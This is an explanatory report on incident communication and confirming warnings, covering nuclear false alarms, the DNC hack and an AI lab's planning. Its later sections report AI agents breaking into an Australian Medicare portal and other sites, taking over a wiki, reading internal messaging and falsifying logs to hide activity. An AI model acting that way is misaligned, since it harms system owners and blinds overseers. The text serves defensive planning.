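After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards might produce less security. He gave three reasons, all of which apply to warnings.

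An extra component may bring down the others. Farnam Street reprints Sagan's example of aircraft engines, in which 40% of engine failures are violent enough to disable all the other engines too. Suppose that each engine has a 10% chance of failing, far above the real figure. One engine then fails 10% of the time. With two engines, the aircraft loses all power 8.2% of the time. With three, it does so 11.5% of the time, which is worse than having only one, because the third engine adds more danger of a violent failure than it removes of a quiet one:

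1 − 0.96³ + 0.06³ ≈ 0.115.

The beta-factor model does not capture this effect because it holds the shared cause fixed regardless of the number of components. A new alerting tool at Larkfield could behave like the third engine if it had permission to change settings across the whole network. Each added channel is also another one an intruder might read.

Redundancy works differently with people than with brake circuits because people know about one another. A guard may be less watchful if she thinks her colleagues are watching. *Redundancy and Reliability* sets out a formal model in which this free-riding makes the larger team less reliable than the smaller one.

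Backups can also encourage people to take more risks. Sagan applied this to Challenger, whose booster joints each had two rubber seals. On the evening before the launch, a NASA official reminded Thiokol's managers of the second seal, and they stopped supporting a delay. But the cold stiffened both seals, so the managers had accepted a danger because they trusted a backup that was exposed to it too. For a developer, the equivalent would be approving a riskier evaluation because a monitor is watching. If a second monitor halves the chance of missing an incident and the company then runs twice as many dangerous evaluations, it is no safer than before.

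Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, replied in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) that small changes in the assumptions reverse Sagan's result. Sagan supposed that one guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn proposed instead that each additional guard leaves the others with 85% or 95% of their previous effectiveness. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

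| Guards | Sagan: each loses 15 points | Bunn: each keeps 85% | Bunn: each keeps 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Sagan's assumption implies that six guards are useless. Bunn found that implausible because people with experience in protecting sites often use far more than six. He added that there was no public data on how strongly guards rely on one another. Larger teams also have other advantages, such as being able to require two people for a sensitive task. But he agreed that a higher guard count can be misleading if a site reaches it by making existing guards work longer hours. A company that covers more nights with the same few responders would make the same mistake.

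*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) records the views of other critics. Yellman thought that Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls. Apostolakis doubted that guards count as redundant, because one guard may not be able to do the job alone. That objection is weaker for on-call responders if each has the power to stop a run. Carroll thought the feeling of safety was redundancy's most important effect, which supports Sagan's worry about risk-taking more than it answers it.

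Ghaffarzadegan also built a computer simulation of Sagan's ideas. Shared failures, modelled as guards who secretly help the attackers, made security worse as the guard force grew, and reliance on others added to the damage. Extra risk-taking did not by itself cause larger forces to reduce security, but it left the system more exposed to a shared failure. The simulation assumes these effects exist, so it can show how they would combine but not how large they are.

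Sagan's argument works best as a warning against counting backups without checking what they share and who feels responsible for them. It does not show that one channel is safer than two. Both responders and channels can be tested, and Bunn recommended exercises to measure how performance changes with team size. He wanted people from outside the guard force to design them, because guards are unlikely to take seriously the idea that they slack off. Guards know when they are being tested, so the exercises probably understate the problem.

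### One cloud account

Suppose Larkfield rents its computers from a cloud provider and runs its chat, login, paging and monitoring under one account. An administrator's mistake, an unpaid bill or a fault at the provider could stop all four. The training runs, which are in a different data centre, would continue.

Suppose monitoring, paging, chat and login all depend on one account, and it fails at 3 a.m. Monitoring stops, so there are no alerts, and the paging system couldn't deliver them anyway. The responder receives no pages, just as on a quiet night, and stays asleep. If a researcher happens to notice something odd, she can't reach her colleagues by chat or log in to stop the run.

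Moving each service to a different provider could make things worse, because the responder needs all four services. If they share an account that is down 1% of the time, and have no other faults, they all work 99% of the time. With four separate providers, each independently down 1% of the time, at least one service would be down 3.9% of the time (1 − 0.99⁴).

Larkfield would do better to keep the shared account and add a second, simpler route that does not use it. Even if that route fails 10% of the time, both will be down only 0.1% of the time (0.01 × 0.1). But if the second route needs the company login, both will still be down 1% of the time, so the second route has to replace every service that the responder would lose.

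| Lost with the account | Simple substitute outside it |
|---|---|
| Monitoring | An outside service that expects a signal from the monitor every minute and telephones the responder if the signals stop |
| Paging | A printed list of telephone numbers, and responders on two mobile networks that share no equipment |
| Chat | A conference-call number that everyone knows |
| Login | A separate way to stop runs, held by a few named people |

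The signal from the monitor matters most, because without it nobody can tell whether the night was safe or the monitor was broken. Larkfield could also have each run pause if the monitor has sent no signal for ten minutes, much as OpenAI's jobs stop if Control Room fails. But a short fault in the account would then interrupt all of Larkfield's research at once.

These figures assume that the account fails at random, but an AI incident may cause the failure. An agent that gets into internal systems could overload or alter the services that staff would use to report it, and responders may have to shut down a service they no longer trust. If Larkfield's account is generally down 1% of the time but 30% of the time when an agent has broken into it, the company should use the 30% figure in its planning.

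The surest way to find dependencies that a list of suppliers misses is to lock a few responders out of their company accounts for an hour on an ordinary working day and ask them to stop a harmless practice run. They may find that the printed contact list is out of date, or that the door to the server room needs the company login. The organisers should keep the date secret so that responders can't prepare, for example by bringing a charged second phone.

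## Out-of-band confirmation

A backup channel helps when the usual one is broken, but someone may also lie on a channel that works. Suppose Marsh gets a chat message at 3 a.m., in the name of Larkfield's head of safety, telling her to restart evaluation 41. She can't verify it by asking in the same chat, because an impostor would say it was genuine.

An out-of-band channel does not depend on the systems or accounts that may have failed or been compromised. Out-of-band confirmation means using such a channel to check a message, who sent it or whether it was received. Whether a channel is out-of-band depends on what is suspected. A telephone call is a good check on a doubtful email, but not if the office telephones run over a network that an intruder may control.

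| Shared with the suspect channel | A check that only looks independent | A better check |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | A second chat application behind the same company login | A telephone call |
| Network | An office telephone that uses the company's internet connection | A mobile phone on its own network |
| Device | A text message that arrives on the laptop in question | A call to a separate handset |
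| Directory | A call to the number given in the suspicious email | A call to a number on a printed list |
| Staff | A colleague who learned of the matter from the same message | Someone who saw the event herself |

Whoever wrote a suspicious email also chose who would answer the phone number in it, so calling that number does not independently confirm the message. People can mistake the call for independent confirmation because it travels over a different network to a different device. A second chat application that shares a login with the first has a similar weakness, even if it comes from a different supplier, because anyone who has stolen the login can read and write in both.

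### Sender, truth and arrival

An out-of-band channel can help to check whether the sender is genuine, whether the claim is true, and whether the warning arrived. An unauthorised sender can make a true claim. In September 2022 an intruder truthfully announced on Uber's internal chat that he had hacked the company, and some employees took it for a joke. A genuine colleague can also pass on a false alarm in good faith.

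If an intruder might be able to delete a warning and reply in the recipient's name, receipt needs to be confirmed through a separate channel. In April 2016 a contractor at the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the US Democratic Party, emailed an FBI agent a link to some computer records. The agent confirmed by text message that he had the records, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Interview of Yared Tamene Wolde-Yohannes*, a transcript of the contractor's sworn account in August 2017. Someone who controlled only the email could not have faked the text message.

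### The FBI's calls to the DNC

In September 2015, Special Agent Hawkins of the FBI called the DNC's main switchboard, which put him through to the help desk. The help desk passed him to Yared Tamene, the contractor who ran the committee's computer systems. Hawkins said that hackers known as "the Dukes" might be on the network.

Tamene wrote in an internal memo that he had "no way of differentiating the call I just received from a prank call". According to New York Times reporting quoted on the blog emptywheel (2016), he did not search very hard even after several more calls, partly because he wasn't sure the caller was a real agent. In WBUR's *Inside The Russian Campaign To Hack The U.S. Election* (2016), one of the reporters said that Tamene did not believe the caller was an agent, but the memo supports only the claim that he could not tell. When Hawkins left voicemails in October, Tamene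 did not call back because he had "nothing to report", a line from the memo reprinted in Graham Cluley's *The shocking failure in how the FBI warned the DNC*.

He could have resolved the doubt in a few minutes by looking up the FBI's public number, calling it and asking for Hawkins. Hawkins could also have suggested this, or gone to the DNC's offices and shown his badge. They first met in February 2016, five months after the first call.

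Still, Tamene's doubts may have done less harm than the usual account implies. He testified that he had taken the call seriously, rated his concern at four or five out of ten, searched the records with his colleagues and told his supervisor. He found nothing. Hawkins had given him only one detail of some web traffic to look for, without dates, times or addresses. Tamene had been widely criticised by the time he testified and had reason to describe himself as diligent, so the memo is probably the better guide to his doubts. But even a technician with no doubts would have had trouble finding the hackers with so little information.

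The FBI has since said it will notify victims sooner and at a higher level, according to *The FBI botched its DNC hack warning in 2016* (2020). A senior person can order a check and spend money on it, though she is no better than a technician at recognising an impostor's voice.

Tamene's caution was reasonable in itself. In 2020 someone using a domain registered abroad posed as a member of Bernie Sanders's staff and tried to talk to at least two other presidential campaigns (Fortune, 2020). The DNC's security chief warned the candidates that such people may try to arrange a call or a meeting so they can record it.

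### A video call full of impostors

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering company Arup received a message, supposedly from the chief financial officer in Britain, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected fraud, but then joined a video call with what looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues. After the call, the employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts, worth about HK$200 million (US$25 million) in all, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office. Hong Kong's police said that everyone else on the call was fake and that the fraudsters had created the figures from existing recordings.

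The employee was right to look for confirmation in another medium, but the fraudsters had arranged the call, just as they might have supplied a telephone number. Seeing several familiar faces probably felt like hearing from several witnesses, though they all came from one source. The call to head office was the first check that the fraudsters did not control.

### Four ways to check a sender

Call-back means ending the conversation and ringing the supposed sender on a number obtained in advance. It defeats an impostor who makes the first contact, even one who imitates the sender's voice well. It fails if an attacker has redirected the real number, perhaps by persuading the telephone company to move it to another SIM card, or has altered the organisation's directory.

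A code word works over any channel, including a bad line, but it no longer identifies anyone once somebody has said it on a call that an intruder was listening to, or typed it into a chat. Larkfield could print a list of words and cross each one off after use. Private knowledge can also expose an impostor by luck. In 2025 somebody impersonated Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, in texts and calls, after hackers had apparently taken the contacts from her personal phone. The Daily Wire's *FBI Investigating Attempt To Impersonate Trump Chief Of Staff*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says that the requests became suspicious when the impostor asked things about President Trump that Wiles should have known.

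A signed message carries a code that the sender's software calculates from the text and a secret number, the private key. Anybody with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the message and that nobody has changed it since. The signature is very hard to forge, but anyone who steals the private key can sign any message. An old message also keeps its valid signature, so a genuine "Restart evaluation 41" from last month would pass the check again unless the text includes a date or serial number. At an AI developer, one of the company's own agents could get hold of an engineer's credentials and may then be able to sign messages as her. It is safer to keep the key on a separate device that signs only when somebody presses a button.

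A two-person rule requires two people to approve an action, so one person who is careless, dishonest or fooled can't carry it out alone. The rule would have done little at Arup if the second approver had been on the same video call. The second person should therefore check the request by a different route, not just review the first person's evidence.

| Method | Stops | Does not stop |
|---|---|---|
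| Call-back | An impostor who makes the first contact | A redirected number or an altered directory |
| Code word | A copied voice or face | Anyone who has overheard or read the word |
| Signed message | Forgery, and changes on the way | A stolen key, or an old message sent again |
| Two-person rule | One person's mistake or dishonesty | A deception that reaches both people |

None of these methods reveals whether a genuine sender has got the facts right.

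### False attack warnings

The best-known tests of that question involve nuclear weapons. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, showed a massive Soviet missile strike. So did screens at the Pentagon and at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles. Officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected the launches and found no sign of any. They called off the alert within minutes. Somebody had fed data from a training exercise into the live system.

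Several command posts had seen the same attack, but that was very weak evidence because one set of computers supplied all their screens. The sensors were independent of the exercise data, so their readings settled whether the attack was real.

On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and then more. The duty staff rang NORAD, which had no sign of an attack. Bomber crews started their engines anyway. The same thing happened three days later. Engineers traced both alarms to a faulty computer chip. NORAD tested its lines by constantly sending messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip had been replacing some of the zeros with other digits. NORAD later changed the test messages so that they no longer looked like warnings.

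On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Soviet ground radars showed nothing, but any missiles would still have been below their horizon. Petrov reported the warning as a false alarm before the radars could confirm or contradict him. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles and that he did not trust the new system, but said he had not been certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for rocket flames.

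In 1979 the officers had evidence that there was no attack, while Petrov had only an absence of evidence for one, so he also relied on an argument about what an enemy would plausibly do. The argument was good, but it would have failed against an enemy who started with five missiles.

### What an independent check is worth

Suppose one in ten of Larkfield's alerts about an agent reaching the internet is real. Suppose also that a separate team's network traffic records show matching activity for 90% of real escapes and 5% of false alarms.

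If the records show the activity, the chance that the escape is real rises from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 67%.

If the records are clear, it falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%.

If the recording system was switched off that night, the records are also empty, but the chance stays at 10%. A responder who cannot tell whether the system was recording may feel reassured for no reason.

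The agent may also have tampered with the records. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that the agents behind the Hugging Face attack tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Suppose half of the escaping agents whose traffic would have appeared in the records erase it first. The records would then show 45% of real escapes, and a clear record would lower the chance of an escape only to about 6%. Larkfield should therefore keep these records on a system that no agent can write to.

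Tamene's search at the DNC was limited by his firewall. He worried that it was not recording the right kind of traffic and replaced it, but the new one came into use only in March 2016. He told the House Intelligence Committee that finding nothing had not lowered his concern, because it is hard to prove a negative. On 28 April his team noticed an intruder behaving conspicuously, and the DNC hired CrowdStrike. Within about 15 days, CrowdStrike's tools had found two Russian groups on the network, the one Tamene's team had spotted in April and the one Hawkins had been ringing about since September.

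Asking another copy of the same model to check an alert about an AI agent is like checking another screen at NORAD. It may help, since copies do not always answer alike, but they are likely to share blind spots. Network records, a cloud provider's bill or a telephone call to the affected system's owner provide evidence from outside the model. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI got its confirmation from Hugging Face, whose own investigation had found the same stolen credentials. Such a match is strong evidence that two companies are looking at the same break-in, but it does little to verify a caller's identity, because the thief also knows which credentials were stolen.

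### When an intruder may be listening

Security staff who discover an intruder usually stop discussing the intrusion on their normal systems. If the intruder reads their plan to lock him out, he can hide, prepare another way in or do his damage first. He can also pose as one of the staff and mislead the others.

In a joint advisory published in September 2020, the cyber agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand listed talking over the affected network among the common mistakes in handling an incident, and told responders to keep all communication out-of-band. The *#StopRansomware Guide* from CISA, the American agency, recommends isolating infected computers in a coordinated way and communicating by telephone or similar means to avoid alerting the attackers. The 2012 NIST guide suggested communicating in person or on paper.

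Attackers have listened in on incident responses often enough to justify the trouble of out-of-band confirmation. In March 2022 Microsoft reported that the criminal group Lapsus$ had joined its victims' crisis calls and internal discussion boards to learn how they were responding. An advisory that the FBI and CISA first issued in November 2023 says that members of another group, Scattered Spider, searched victims' email and chat for any mention of the intrusion, joined the calls about removing them, and used what they heard to plan new ways in. An intruder can easily join a call unnoticed when forty people are on it and many of them have never met. The commander can take a roll-call by voice and remove anyone whom nobody can vouch for.

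In the DNC case, Hawkins asked from the start for a stealthy investigation. Tamene read about the Dukes on computers outside the DNC's network, wrote nothing about the matter on its systems, and told his supervisor about each conversation in person or by telephone. After he and Hawkins met in February, they emailed each other on a separate system. When his team found the intruder on 28 April, they worked until about three the next morning on non-DNC equipment.

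All this was sound practice, but a warning passed on only by word of mouth leaves no record for others to find. Tamene told the committee that he did not know at the time what his supervisor did with the information he passed on. The chief operating officer and the lawyers became involved in April 2016, when the FBI asked for records that Tamene could not release without permission. A handwritten note given to the chief operating officer the previous September would have been just as safe from the hackers and much harder to overlook.

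According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents in the July 2026 incident reached Hugging Face's internal messaging platform. An AI company should therefore assume that a misbehaving agent can read what staff write about stopping it. A human intruder has to choose which conversations to follow, but a group of agents could read all of them within minutes and write convincing replies in a colleague's style.

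Many companies now let AI assistants read mail, summarise meetings and draft answers. If an assistant runs on the suspect model or a closely related one, any channel it can access is in-band. Larkfield's emergency channel should therefore have no AI assistant on it, not even one that takes minutes. Like the backup route for a failed cloud account, the channel has to work without the company login. It also needs a printed list of who is entitled to join. Staff should set this up before an incident, because people who try to create a secure group during an intrusion tend to send the invitations by company email.

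The same caution applies to the other party's channels. If Larkfield's agent has broken into a hospital, it may be able to read the hospital's email, so Larkfield should telephone instead.

### Hotlines between governments

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to encode, send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed on a direct link in June 1963, and it opened that August. It began as a pair of teleprinters, machines that print typed messages, and each side wrote in its own language. It has never been a telephone, although films show a red one. Written messages give the reader time to think and a text to reread.

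Operators have tested the link around the clock since it opened. The Americans send a message at every even hour and the Russians at every odd one, often a passage from literature or an encyclopedia. Each side knows when to expect a message and can notice if one is missing, so a fault in either direction stays hidden for two hours at most. The operators choose texts that nobody could read as a hint or a threat, and NORAD's test messages of 1980 are a good argument for doing so.

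The link is good evidence of who is writing and whether the message arrived, but much weaker evidence that the message is true. A statement the recipient can check independently is therefore more useful than an assurance. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that aircraft were leaving a US carrier only to help the ship. The Soviet government could not verify his intentions from the message, but it could watch where the aircraft went.

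The United States and China have been trying to set up something similar for AI. They discussed an emergency channel in California in 2023, but follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024 went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Interest revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic unveiled its Mythos model.

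On 25 September 2026, after President Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day but wrote "AI incidents" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The announcement gave no starting date and did not say which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026).

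In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, which would let either promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this. By late November, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel was working.

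Experts who spoke to VOA disagreed about what the channel should carry. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger is much easier to observe and would come earlier, but it could produce many messages, given how many organisations OpenAI alone has informed of incidents.

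Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and probably dedicated technical staff. Without such rules, the officials responsible for the telephone line might learn of an incident from the news.

The hardest message to send would be "One of our companies' agents is in your power grid, and we did not order it." The receiver would have to consider whether the agent was a deliberate attack and the warning a cover story. The sender could not prove its good intentions over a text link, but it could include facts that the receiver can test, such as the addresses the agent is using and when the company will cut it off. If the traffic stops at that time, the receiver will have confirmed part of the message with its own instruments. The sender would have to reveal some details about its company's systems, and Triolo thought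 how long the channel lasted would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

A hotline also works only if both governments answer it. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A daily test message would let each side distinguish a refusal from a broken line, though it would not prevent the refusal.

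### Confirming while acting

Confirmation takes time, and a responder may feel that she has none. Suppose a caller who says he works for a hospital tells Marsh that Larkfield's agent is inside the hospital's appointment system. She thinks there is a 50% chance that he is genuine, and finding out will take 20 minutes. If the agent is there, it does $10,000 of harm a minute. Marsh could let the agent run while she confirms the report. She could immediately order the full response, which means wiping the machines and cancelling every password. That would waste $500,000 if the caller is a prankster. Or she could pause the agent, at a cost of $2,000, and make her calls while it is stopped.

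| What Marsh does | Average cost of being unsure |
|---|---|
| Confirms, then acts | 0.5 × 20 × $10,000 = $100,000 |
| Orders the full response at once | 0.5 × $500,000 = $250,000 |
| Pauses the agent and confirms during the pause | $2,000 |

The pause costs $2,000 and may prevent $200,000 of harm, so it would be worthwhile even if the chance that the caller is genuine were only about 1%. If the responder can find a first step that she can undo, she mostly doesn't have to choose between speed and care.

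She should choose that step herself and not take it from the message. Fraudsters ask for things that nobody can reverse, such as a transfer, a password or a copy of the records, and they usually say it is urgent. By his sworn account, Tamene acted sensibly. He started searching his own records straight away, since that did no harm even if Hawkins was a prankster. When the FBI asked for the records themselves, he had his staff prepare them but sent nothing until the lawyers had agreed, about ten days later.

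The American military also took reversible steps. In November 1979, fighter aircraft and the president's emergency command plane took off, without the president, while officers were still checking the sensors. But launching aircraft is not entirely reversible when an adversary may be watching and can't tell a precaution from preparation for an attack. Larkfield has a smaller version of this problem if its agent has been trained to persist, because the agent may look for a way around a half-measure it can see. The first step should stop the agent completely and leave only the decision to restart it for later.

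## Notifying outside institutions

A company that has stopped its agent still has to deal with whatever the agent did in other people's systems. The owners of those systems may not know anything happened until the company tells them. The best-documented such warning is an email OpenAI sent to an Australian government agency in September 2026. It was late and went to the wrong place, and the agency then took several days to act on it.

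### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia administers Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and ran a website where researchers could look up figures on medical spending. In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental model, not intended for release, the task of finding out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figures and got into the non-public part of the website to look for them. In a statement reproduced in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

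On 23 November the minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Most of the entries below come from a timeline that Information Age put together from them. Times are in Australian Eastern Standard Time.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The agent gets into the website |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident |
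| 10 September, 2.42 a.m. | OpenAI emails an address where Services Australia takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September, 2.12 p.m. | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 14 September | Staff start testing whether the flaw is real |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw and grade the incident "low" in impact; the Australian Signals Directorate hears of it at 5.26 p.m., and the website goes offline at 6 p.m. |
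| 16 September | The directorate contacts OpenAI's Australian team |
| 17 September | The agency briefs Gallagher's advisers |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator hear of it |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident |

Published accounts disagree about some of these dates. Many, including Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, date the break-in to 18 June rather than 19 June. Both dates are right, because 4 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia was 11 a.m. on 18 June in San Francisco. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* gives 18 July, which is probably a mistake. The 84 days in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* run from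 the American date of the break-in to the Australian date of the email. The elapsed time was just under 83 days.

### Where the time went

About 88 days passed between the break-in and the shutdown of the website. For the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. For the next 29, it knew and did not tell the agency. Services Australia then had the warning for about five and a half days. Better monitoring might have shortened the first period, but only the other two concern how a warning is passed on.

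OpenAI said it had spent the time between discovery and notice "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since the incident was found in a review of billions of runs. But the agency mainly needed to know that an agent had got in, when and how, and OpenAI probably knew most of that when it wrote the incident up.

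OpenAI also missed an easy opportunity to raise the incident with the Australian government. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which relays reporting by Guardian Australia. It is not publicly known whether Altman had heard of the incident by then. If he hadn't, the security team's warning had not reached him before the meeting.

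When OpenAI did write, it described a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to an inbox meant for suspected flaws. The email reported a break-in that had already happened, but anyone sorting that inbox would naturally treat it as another tip about a possible weakness. Jason Kwon of OpenAI later explained that staff had seen this as a technical matter and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. He accepted that going directly to government officials would have been better, White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

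Contacting technical staff was sensible, because they had to repair the website, but the inbox was a poor way to reach them. Services Australia has a 24-hour security operations centre, and the signals directorate runs a 24-hour telephone line for cyber incidents. A call to either could have got the warning to a specialist within minutes.

Despite four weeks of checking, the email also seems to have been wrong about credentials, such as passwords. It said that OpenAI had found no evidence of access to them, and a briefing paper for Gallagher repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement said that the model had retrieved credentials. The two statements may refer to different kinds of credential, but nobody who relied on the email would have had a reason to change any passwords.

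### The agency's part

Services Australia found the email after 35½ hours. According to Tom's Hardware, the inbox was "looked at once a day" and attracted hoaxes. Checks every 24 hours should have found the email sooner, so the check on Thursday 10 September must have missed it, come before it arrived or not taken place. Gallagher conceded that the agency could manage the inbox better.

Testing the flaw then took until Tuesday, with a weekend in between. The agency had to verify the email's claim, and its own testers were the right people to do it. But it could have called OpenAI on the Friday afternoon and taken the website offline as a precaution while it checked. Researchers would have lost access to some statistics for a few days. Each side apparently waited for the other to act. Information Age's timeline records no contact with OpenAI until the signals directorate got in touch on 16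 September, and no call from OpenAI to ask whether anyone had read its email.

The grade of "low" was fair for the damage done, since the website held no sensitive data and nothing suggested that the agent still had access. But it was far too low for the danger revealed, because this was the first known case of an AI agent breaking into an Australian government system. The agency planned to brief the minister's office at a "regular catchup", but Gallagher asked for an urgent meeting as soon as her office heard. The grade therefore appears to have delayed the warning from reaching someone who considered the incident more urgent.

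The AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, and might not have heard even then if Gallagher's office had not sent a text message asking whether the agency had involved the institute. Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, replied that it had not. The first work was to verify the flaw, limit the damage and search for further intrusion. That order is sensible for a cyber incident, but nobody had the separate job of deciding who else should know.

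Australia's national audit office (ANAO) had identified the underlying weakness in 2024. It found that Services Australia's arrangements for cyber incidents were only partly effective and set no time limits for triage (sorting reports by urgency), escalation or notifying others. The agency agreed to all ten recommendations addressed to it, including one to set time limits for internal and external reporting. The published timeline contains no sign that such a limit governed any step in September 2026.

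The agency has also been slow to send its own notices. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25 it reported 165 data breaches to the privacy regulator, 117 of them (71%) at least 50 days after learning of the breach, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. OpenAI's 29 days were shorter than most of these delays. The comparison is rough because data breaches often require a long assessment of whose information was involved, but it suggests that late notice is common in large organisations and not peculiar to AI companies.

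OpenAI is therefore mostly to blame for the delay. It had the warning for about five times as long as the agency did before the website went offline, and it chose the address to send it to. The agency's delay of five and a half days did little harm because the agent had long since finished. If an agent had still been inside, the same delay could have done much more harm.

### What OpenAI and Australia promised

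On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the access and for its response. According to Tilo's *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* (2026), OpenAI had wanted to give each agency a complete account, but now accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It promised to tell any further agencies "promptly and directly" and to keep them updated. It has strengthened its network restrictions and is setting up a taskforce of independent Australian experts to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year.

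Kwon told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that OpenAI would now notify those affected immediately. The company is also searching its agents' activity back to November 2025 for other breaches, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). These intentions are better than OpenAI's in August, but they don't yet amount to a procedure because the published promises don't specify how many hours "immediately" allows, whom staff will call or what they will do if nobody answers.

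The Australian government ordered a rapid review on 24 September. In its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked the review to examine reporting thresholds, escalation pathways and what AI firms should have to tell the government. On 10 November, Prime Minister Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The recommendations include considering mandatory reports of cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour, stronger criminal law and closer work between the AI Safety Institute and the cyber agencies, according to *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026). The government also plans a regulator that can impose large fines.

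One recommendation could work against the reporting duty. The review proposed that officials consider a criminal offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm (UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*), so a company that reported an incident promptly might give prosecutors their first evidence against it. Companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Similarly, in American aviation, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation to a confidential safety programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. For AI companies, such protection would probably have to cover the act of reporting but not the underlying negligence, because otherwise a careless company could avoid penalties by reporting.

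### Other organisations that agents reached

OpenAI's August review found activity at four Australian organisations. The dates below come from *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| Organisation | What OpenAI says its agents did | Told on |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Retrieved internal files, credentials and statistics | 10 September |
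| Victorian Department of Health | Retrieved survey statistics that may not have been meant for the public | 10 September |
| New South Wales Bureau of Crime Statistics and Research | Retrieved system settings and logs through a public crime map | 18 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Tried and failed to get past access controls | 24 September |

OpenAI said that the last case did not meet its threshold for disclosure, though it informed the institute anyway. Leaving failed attempts out of public reports makes some sense, since they would otherwise fill the reports of a company running billions of tests. It makes less sense not to tell the owner of the targeted system, because the owner can check whether the attempt really failed, while the developer can see only its own side of the exchange. The failed attempt was also part of the same incident as the one at Services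 Australia, which the agent moved on to after trying the institute.

On 24 September Marles said the agents' dealings with the other three organisations appeared to be "entirely normal". OpenAI's fuller account four days later doesn't fit that description well. He may have been working from an early summary. OpenAI's promise to send updates "as further facts emerge" matters partly because ministers repeat what they were first told.

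Developers also need to decide what counts as an incident for the owner of an affected site. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki. OpenAI officials knew about the episode but did not disclose it until Reuters had reported it. The company said that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. That may justify not publishing a new case for researchers, but it does not justify failing to tell the site's owner, who is especially unlikely to notice by herself because the site is dormant.

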